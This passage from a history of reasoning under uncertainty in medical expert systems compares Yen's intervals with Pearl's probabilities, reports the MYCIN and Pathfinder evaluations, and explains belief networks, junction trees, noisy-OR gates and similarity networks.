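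Ruspini, Lowrance and Strat (1992) defended the intervals themselves in *Understanding Evidential Reasoning*, arguing that the theory has an interpretation in classical probability, with intervals that represent ignorance about the probabilities. Pearl doubted that the intervals could do this after Dempster's rule had narrowed them, as in the prisoners' case. He also noted that belief functions cannot, in general, exactly represent some common kinds of partial knowledge, such as that of a physician who knows well how often a disease causes a symptom but has no idea how common the disease is.

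*Artificial Intelligence* published another paper on the dispute, a short note by Lee (1988) called *A Comparison of Two Evidential Reasoning Schemes*, which compares the two approaches to evidence on a hierarchy.

### Yen's middle way

Yen wanted intervals that do bound a probability. An expert states the probability of each group given a finding, and the program removes the priors before it applies Dempster's rule and restores them afterwards. The program does not use the priors to divide any belief left on a group among its members.

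His worked example has four hypotheses, h₁ to h₄, with priors of 0.10, 0.40, 0.25 and 0.25. The first finding is certain and assigns a probability of 0.9 to {h₁, h₂} and 0.1 to {h₃, h₄}. The second finding, if present, would give h₁ a probability of 0.67, but its probability of being present is only 0.3, and the expert says nothing about what its absence would mean. It therefore contributes 0.3 × 0.67 = 0.201 to h₁, 0.099 to the other three together, and 0.7 to the whole frame.

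| Set | Mass from the first finding | Mass from the second finding | Combined mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| {h₁} | | 0.201 | 0.314 |
| {h₂} | | | 0.069 |
| {h₁, h₂} | 0.9 | | 0.547 |
| {h₃, h₄} | 0.1 | | 0.070 |
| {h₂, h₃, h₄} | | 0.099 | |
| All four | | 0.7 | |

More than half of the belief stays on the pair {h₁, h₂}. Pearl's method would divide that 0.547 in the ratio of the priors, one to four, which adds 0.109 to h₁ and 0.438 to h₂:

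| Hypothesis | Prior | Yen's interval | Pearl's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.10 | 0.314 to 0.861 | 0.424 |
| h₂ | 0.40 | 0.069 to 0.616 | 0.506 |
| h₃ | 0.25 | 0 to 0.070 | 0.035 |
| h₄ | 0.25 | 0 to 0.070 | 0.035 |

Yen concludes that h₁ is more likely than h₃ or h₄ and that we cannot tell whether h₁ or h₂ is more likely. He also treats h₂ as incomparable with h₃ and h₄, but only because the lower end of h₂'s interval, 0.069, is 0.001 below the upper end of theirs, an overlap too small to take seriously.

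The model avoids the problem that MYCIN and PROSPECTOR had with three or more competing hypotheses, because it does not require findings to be independent given the negation of each hypothesis. But it assumes, as Pearl's does, that a finding about a group of hypotheses is as probable under a smaller set within the group as under the whole group. Yen applies this assumption only where two findings concern groups that overlap in a smaller set, and he regards it as a consequence of combining evidence, not a device for getting exact numbers.

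This restraint is hard to justify fully. For h₁ to reach 0.861, the first finding would have to occur almost only with h₁ whenever the second is absent. If the first finding is always equally probable under h₁ and h₂, the probability of h₁ cannot exceed its prior of 0.424, because the absence of a finding that favors h₁ cannot make h₁ more probable. Yen's wide interval is right for an expert who does not know how the first finding divides between h₁ and h₂, but too wide for one who knows that it does not distinguish them.

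### Choosing a treatment

If one drug treats both h₁ and h₂, as was often true of MYCIN's families of bacteria, the dispute does not matter, because the lower and upper limits for the pair are both 0.93 and Pearl's probabilities for h₁ and h₂ also sum to 0.93.

If each hypothesis needs its own drug and the physician can give only one, treating h₂ is the better choice on Pearl's numbers, provided that the two mistakes are equally harmful. But with priors of 0.15 and 0.35 instead of 0.10 and 0.40, and the same likelihood ratios, h₁ would be more probable, at 0.55 to 0.39. Yen's intervals give no basis for choosing between the drugs, but they are a reason to look for a finding that separates h₁ from h₂, or to check how reliable the priors are, if there is time.

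If there is no time, the physician must still choose, and any choice implies some view of how likely the two are. Sometimes the intervals are enough to decide. Suppose missing h₁ does three times as much harm as missing h₂. Even if all the undivided belief belongs to h₂, the expected harm of leaving h₁ untreated is 3 × 0.314 = 0.94, against 0.616 for h₂. The physician should therefore treat h₁ wherever the true probabilities lie in the intervals, and Pearl's probabilities lead to the same choice.

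Reading only the lower limit can be dangerous. In the elimination case, the belief in a cause outside the liver is 0, but its plausibility is 0.40 and its Bayesian probability is 0.39. A physician who saw only the belief might not look for a blocked bile duct. Stopping an oral contraceptive, however, does the patient little harm, so a probability of 0.24 or a belief of 0.294 is reason enough to do it while the search for a blockage continues.

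## Tests against experts and the move to belief networks

Worked examples can show that two calculi disagree, but not how often the disagreement would change a patient's treatment. The Stanford group formally tested MYCIN from the early 1970s, but the first tests only measured whether specialists approved of the program's advice as a whole.

According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter of the 1984 MYCIN book, two early studies each used 15 patients with bacteria in the blood. In both, specialists approved of about 75% of MYCIN's advice. The MYCIN group had hoped for 90%, but nobody knew what rating a human expert would get. The reviewers also knew they were judging a computer, and one objected that a doctor would have to see the patient to judge how sick he was.

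### The blinded trial of MYCIN

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, removed both problems. A physician who did not know MYCIN's rules for meningitis picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records and summarized each one up to the start of treatment. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed drugs from these summaries. The treatment the patient had actually received was the tenth prescription for each case.

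Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. They saw the prescriptions in random order and in a standard format, and did not know that one of the prescribers was a program. Each judge classed each prescription as equivalent to his own choice, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable. With ten cases and eight judges, each prescriber received 80 ratings.

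| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, of 80 | Cases in which most judges approved, of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 34 to 50 (average 55.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 for three of them, 1 for two |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
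| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN also covered the treatable causes without prescribing more drugs than necessary. The hospital's physicians gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

MYCIN led the best Stanford specialist by only two ratings out of 80. The paper's statistical test shows that the ten prescribers did not all do equally well, which was likely from the student's score alone, but it does not show that MYCIN was better than the specialists.

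The judges also often disagreed with one another. Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, later analyzed the same data and found that two judges agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59% of the time. Letsinger also scored the judges' own recommendations as if they had been prescribers. The judges averaged 70%, and half of them scored above every prescriber, including MYCIN. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that MYCIN performed like a good hospital specialist rather than a leading authority on meningitis.

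The trial gives little evidence about certainty factors (CFs), because it tested the rules, the calculus and the choice of drugs together. Yu and colleagues attributed the good result mostly to the rules. The program's knowledge of meningitis was more detailed than most physicians', and it never overlooked a rare disease. Five of the seven failures to cover a treatable cause came from a single case of tuberculous meningitis, where a week of headaches before admission was a subtle clue. A program with the same rules and a different way of combining evidence might have done just as well.

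### How coarse the numbers could be

Clancey and Cooper's experiment with rounded CFs, which used the same ten cases, came closer to testing the calculus. The full results cover five scales, and the table adds what each scale did to MYCIN's two most common values:

| Distance between allowed CFs | 0.8 becomes | 0.2 becomes | Cases with a different list of organisms | Cases with a different treatment |
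|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 3 |

The two finest scales left the most common values unchanged, so their small effect is not surprising. The coarsest scale made every rule of 0.8 certain and deleted every rule of 0.2, so the seven treatments that stayed the same under it are more informative.

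The result also bears on Clancey's argument with Yu about very weak rules. Rounding to the nearest 0.2 turns a CF of 0.05 into 0, which removes the weakest of Yu's rules, yet the treatment did not change in any of the ten cases.

*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives two reasons for MYCIN's stability besides its use of drugs that cover many organisms. Chains of rules were short and their premises were often certain, so multiplying CFs along a chain changed little. Except for a few important attributes, a single rule usually supplied the conclusion, so the program had no CFs to combine.

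These reasons limit what the experiment can show, because even an unsound calculus will seldom do harm in a program that seldom needs it. Clancey and Cooper also changed only the numbers on the rules and kept the combining formula the same, so they did not test the formula. The group drew the modest conclusion that the exact CFs mattered less than the content and structure of the rules. That was probably right for meningitis, but the experiment does not show that it holds in a field with longer chains of inference, or one in which many rules bear on each question.

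### Three methods on the same lymph nodes

To test a calculus, researchers have to compare it with others that are given the same knowledge. Heckerman did this with Pathfinder, a program that helps pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases from tissue under a microscope. Researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California began the project in 1983, and the pathologist Bharat Nathwani supplied the expert knowledge. These diseases are hard to diagnose. In one study of almost 9,000 malignant lymphomas, specialists had to change as many as 65% of general pathologists' diagnoses for certain diseases.

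Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1992), in *Toward Normative Expert Systems*, describe how the program changed methods. The first version used strict logical rules that ignored uncertainty, and it annoyed Nathwani with irrelevant questions because it worked through the rules in a fixed order. The second version used Barnett's form of Dempster's rule, in which evidence supports single diseases only, and Nathwani was satisfied with it. The group then noticed that it could read Nathwani's numbers as probabilities, and replaced Dempster's rule with simple Bayes (the "Idiot Bayes" method) without telling him. After a few cases he said, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

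The formal test followed in 1988, and Heckerman (2013), in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, reports it. All three methods started from the same numbers, Nathwani's estimates of how often each disease shows each feature and how common each disease is:

- Simple Bayes is the method that had impressed Nathwani.
- The odds-likelihood method is MYCIN's combining formula in Heckerman's interpretation, with the final probabilities rescaled to add up to 1.
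- The "naive Dempster-Shafer" method gives each disease its own frame, "this disease" or "not this disease". It treats the probability of the disease after one feature as a mass on that disease, and combines the masses by Dempster's rule.

Heckerman drew 26 old cases at random, each with a different diagnosis. A pathology resident listed the features she saw, and Nathwani, who saw only her lists, gave his own probabilities for the diseases. Heckerman excluded two cases because the lists confused Nathwani and two of the methods gave every disease a probability of zero. For the other 24, Nathwani rated each method's output from 0 to 10 without knowing which method had produced it.

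Heckerman also measured how much the errors would matter to a patient. Nathwani imagined having each disease and receiving each possible wrong diagnosis, then stated what risk of immediate death he would accept to escape that situation. The unit of risk is the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death. Mistaking a viral infection for cat-scratch disease leads to a few weeks of needless antibiotics, but mistaking Hodgkin's disease for a viral infection can be fatal.

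| Method | Average rating, 0 to 10 | Average loss compared with Nathwani's diagnosis, in micromorts | Same diagnosis as the standard, of 24 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 8.52 | 831 | 17 |
| Odds-likelihood | 7.33 | 831 | 17 |
| Naive Dempster-Shafer | 0.03 | 10,587 | 12 |

The loss from the Dempster-Shafer method amounts to about one additional chance in 100 of death, and the method was statistically significantly worse than the other two. The evidence for a difference in ratings between those two was weaker (a significance level of 0.07), and their diagnoses led to the same loss for patients.

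This is strong evidence that the method of combination can matter in a real program, which several researchers had denied at workshops on uncertainty. It is weak evidence against belief functions because, as Heckerman says, the version that failed was a bad one. In the jaundice example, widened bile ducts lower the probability of hepatitis from 0.40 to 0.07, but the naive method enters this 0.07 as support for hepatitis. After a second, independent finding of the same kind, it gives hepatitis 0.13, or 0.08 after rescaling, while Bayes' theorem gives 0.004. The method cannot count evidence against a disease, and it counts the prior again with every finding. A Gordon–Shortliffe tree could represent evidence against hepatitis and evidence for a group of diseases, but Heckerman did not test one.

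The test gave certainty factors more favorable conditions than they had in MYCIN. Nathwani found likelihood ratios much harder to estimate directly than probabilities, so Heckerman calculated each ratio from Nathwani's probabilities. The odds-likelihood results therefore show how MYCIN's formula performs with consistent inputs, but CFs that an expert states rule by rule may not be consistent.

In five of the 24 cases, Nathwani preferred the odds-likelihood output. Heckerman suspects that two errors partly canceled each other. Some features depended on one another, so both methods counted evidence twice and became too confident. But the odds-likelihood method also tends to even out the differences between diseases when there are several rivals, which would have offset some of the overconfidence. Correcting the double counting requires representing the dependence between features, which none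 of the three methods could do.

### The alarm and the earthquake again

A belief network can. It is a graph in which each node is an uncertain variable and each arrow means that the probabilities of one variable may depend directly on another. The arrows may not form a cycle. Each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the variables with arrows into it. Multiplying the right entry from every table gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

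P(all variables) = the product, over the variables, of P(variable | its parents)

The alarm story defeated certainty factors because its rules lacked detachment and locality. Heckerman gives these probabilities for it:

| Variable | Parents | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | none | 0.0001 |
| Earthquake | none | 0.0003 |
| Alarm | burglary, earthquake | 0.01 with neither, 0.95 with a burglary only, 0.20 with an earthquake only, 0.96 with both |
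| Dr. Watson calls | alarm | 0.8 with the alarm, 0.4 without |
| Mrs. Gibbons calls | alarm | 0.4 with the alarm, 0.04 without |
| Newscast of an earthquake | earthquake | 0.9 with an earthquake, 0.0002 without |

These 12 numbers replace the 63 that six yes-or-no variables would need if any variable could depend on any other. They also match the CFs in the earlier rules. Watson's call has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.4 = 2 for the alarm, which is a CF of 0.5 in Heckerman's interpretation, and Mrs. Gibbons's call has a ratio of 10, which is a CF of 0.9.

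Suppose both neighbors have called. The probability of both calls is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 if the alarm is ringing and 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016 if it is not. After a burglary the alarm almost always rings, so the probability of both calls is about 0.305. Without a burglary it rarely rings, and the probability is about 0.019. The calls are therefore 16 times as likely after a burglary as without one, which raises the probability of a burglary from 0.0001 to 0.0016.

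The following table shows the results of the same arithmetic for each state of Holmes's knowledge. The last two columns compare the strength of the evidence for a burglary, expressed as a CF, with the CF that the rules compute.

| What Holmes knows | Alarm | Earthquake | Burglary | CF for burglary, from the network | CF for burglary, from the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |
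| The newscast only | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Both calls | 0.17 | 0.0012 | 0.0016 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Both calls and the newscast | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.0006 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

The two methods agree when the calls are the only evidence, but adding the newscast lowers the probability of a burglary only in the network. On a night without calls, the newscast does not change the network's probability of a burglary, but under the rules it counts as strong evidence of one. The network needs no separate rule about how earthquakes bear on burglaries, because the effect follows from the table for the alarm.

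All the arrows in this network run from cause to effect, the direction physicians prefer. Nathwani had insisted that he could estimate how often a disease produces a feature much more reliably than how strongly a feature suggests a disease. The program can still reason from effect to cause using Bayes' theorem, but the network needs priors. They matter here because a CF of 0.94 sounds like near certainty, while the chance of a burglary is about one in 600.

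### Exact answers when the graph has loops

Adding up the probabilities of every combination of values works for six variables but not for a hundred. Pearl's message passing was fast on trees, but many real networks have loops. For example, two diseases that can each cause the same two symptoms form a loop with those symptoms.

Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter published an exact method for general networks in 1988. Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues (1993), in *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems*, review it and what followed. The program first rebuilds the graph:

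1. It links any two variables that are parents of the same variable, and drops the arrows.
2. It adds links until every loop of four or more variables has a shortcut across it.
3. It gathers each largest set of variables that all have links to one another into a group, and arranges the groups in a tree, called a junction tree.

Neighboring groups then exchange tables about the variables they share, once in each direction. The alarm network has four groups: burglary, earthquake and alarm; earthquake and newscast; alarm and Watson; alarm and Mrs. Gibbons. The largest table has only eight entries.

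As with Shenoy and Shafer's tree of questions, the amount of computation grows exponentially only with the size of the largest group of variables. Computation can therefore be easy for a sparse network of hundreds of variables but impossible for a small one in which all the variables affect one another. Spiegelhalter and colleagues note that the same software could handle both probabilities and other calculi.

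Their own example is a network for newborn babies who are blue from lack of oxygen, built with the Great Ormond Street children's hospital in London. It has 20 variables, including six possible heart and lung conditions, and the experts supplied 230 numbers. The network connects the disease to the reported findings through physical steps, such as how far blood mixes in the heart and how it flows through the lungs. An electrocardiogram report of an enlarged left ventricle raises the probability of one rare malformation from 0.22 to 0.64. An earlier model, with only a disease and independent findings, had performed disappointingly.

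### Several diseases at once

A belief network can give each disease its own node, which allows a patient to have any number of diseases. But a symptom with many possible causes needs a large probability table. If ten diseases can each cause a symptom, they can be present or absent in 1,024 combinations, and an expert would have to supply a probability for each one.

Heckerman (2013), in *Similarity Networks for the Construction of Multiple-Fault Belief Networks*, explains the usual remedy, which Pearl called the noisy OR-gate. It assumes that each disease present has its own chance, pᵢ, of producing the symptom, whatever else the patient has. The symptom is absent only if every disease fails to produce it and it does not arise for some other reason, which has probability p₀:

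P(symptom) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × the product of (1 − pᵢ) over the diseases present

Ten diseases now need 11 numbers. Heckerman's example is peritonitis, inflammation of the lining of the abdomen, which appendicitis or a ruptured ectopic pregnancy can cause. If their chances of causing it were 0.3 and 0.8, a patient with both would have it with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.86. MYCIN used the same formula to combine two supporting rules, but here it runs from disease to symptom. Its assumption is much easier to defend in this direction, because blood from a ruptured tube and substances leaking from an inflamed appendix irritate the lining by separate routes.

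Heckerman (2013), in *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults*, later compared this model with simple Bayes and with a model equivalent to MYCIN's combining function. The test used 20 difficult cases from the *American Journal of Medicine*, often of patients with several disorders. The noisy OR-gate agreed most closely with the standard.

### Saying that a finding does not distinguish

None of this yet lets an expert state that a finding points to a group of diseases but does not distinguish between them, which is the statement that started the search for new calculi. An ordinary belief network has no convenient way to express it. An arrow from "disease" to "widened ducts" shows that the finding depends on the disease, but not that it is equally common in three of the five diseases.

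Heckerman developed similarity networks while building Pathfinder, partly for this purpose. The expert first draws a graph that links similar diseases, with a path between any two diseases. For each directly linked pair, the expert then draws a small belief network containing only the findings that help tell those two apart. A simple procedure merges the small networks into one.

Heckerman illustrates this with five causes of a severe sore throat: viral infection, strep throat, mononucleosis, and two deeper infections, tonsillar cellulitis and peritonsillar abscess. Leaving a finding out of the small network for two diseases means it has the same probability under both. In the expert's view, fever alone does not help distinguish strep throat from a viral infection, but a patient with a high fever is more likely to look gravely ill, which does help. Fever therefore stays in the small network,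 with an arrow to "toxic appearance" but no arrow from the disease.

A partition also reduces the number of probabilities the expert must estimate. For each finding, the expert divides the diseases into sets whose members have the same probabilities, and gives one estimate per set. For widened bile ducts in the jaundice example, he would put hepatitis, cirrhosis and oral contraceptives in one set with a probability of 0.05, and put gallstones (0.90) and pancreatic cancer (0.85) in sets of their own.

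Each finding can have its own partition of the hypotheses, so the groups need not form a tree. One partition could divide bacteria by gram stain and another by shape, which a hypothesis tree did not allow.

Partitions also narrow the dispute over ignorance, because the expert now states that a finding is equally common in every member of a group, which Pearl's method had to assume. But an expert who does not know whether the finding is equally common still cannot record that ignorance, so Gordon and Shortliffe's objection remains in that case.

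### What the dependencies were worth

The new Pathfinder needed 74,854 probabilities, compared with 16,620 for the version that used simple Bayes. The program derived 61,118 of them from partitions, which left Nathwani 13,736 to estimate, fewer than before. Drawing the similarity network took about 35 hours, and building the whole model took about 85 hours, up from 48.

Heckerman and Nathwani (1991), in *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*, tested whether the extra work had made the diagnoses more accurate. A pathologist who was not a leading specialist entered the features of 53 referred cases into both versions, and Nathwani rated the results without knowing which version had produced them.

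| | Simple Bayes version | Belief network version |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, 0 to 10 | 7.99 | 8.94 |
| Same diagnosis as the standard, of 53 cases | 47 | 50 |
| Average loss, in micromorts | 340 | 16 |

The difference in ratings was unlikely to be due to chance (a significance level of 0.007). The difference in losses was less certain (0.08) because it came from a few serious errors. Nathwani valued a micromort at $20, so the better version was worth about $6,000 per case to a patient with his preferences, and three cases would cover the cost of the additional 40 hours.

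Heckerman and Nathwani then looked for the cause of each large difference. The belief network did clearly better in 12 cases, but only three of these involved features that depended on one another and that the pathologist had observed. In five, the network helped indirectly, because Nathwani gave better estimates when he could state the color of a cell's cytoplasm for each type of cell instead of averaging over the types in his head. Partitions had improved the estimates in four cases, and in two he had learned more since the first version. Much of the improvement attributed to the calculus therefore came from better knowledge, though the new representation helped him express it.

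They also conclude that the program was at least as accurate as Nathwani, but the study's design does not support this. Nathwani had supplied the program's probabilities, and the standard was his own judgment of the same list of features, so the study measured how well the program reproduced his opinion. They rejected the true disease as a standard because the pathologist who entered the features sometimes misread the tissue, and in an earlier study such mistakes had completely hidden the difference between the two versions. In practice, recognizing the features could matter more than combining them correctly. The commercial version, Intellipath, came with a videodisc of images to help users recognize features. About 200 pathologists were using Intellipath in 1992.

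### After the change of method

In 1992, Heckerman and Shortliffe called belief networks a promising way to build practical expert systems, but the networks were not yet in common use. That same year, Heckerman and colleagues called certainty factors the most popular method for managing uncertainty in rule-based systems.

Gordon and Shortliffe published a short retrospective on their tree method in *Artificial Intelligence* in 1993. That year Spiegelhalter and colleagues wrote that probability had "made a comeback" in the field, where researchers had once considered it inadequate for representing knowledge and impossible to compute. Researchers had answered the computational objection by exploiting independence, which an expert can often judge before giving any numbers. Other groups built similarity networks to diagnose sleep disorders, eye diseases and inefficient gas turbines.

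Research on belief functions remains active in 2025 and 2026, but much of it no longer relies on rules written by experts. The work on car sensors, on neural networks with layers that combine masses, and on weighting sources by their past reliability takes its masses from instruments or learned models. Certainty factors appear less often, although MYCIN's formula for agreeing evidence is still one of the pooling rules that Tammet and colleagues analyze.
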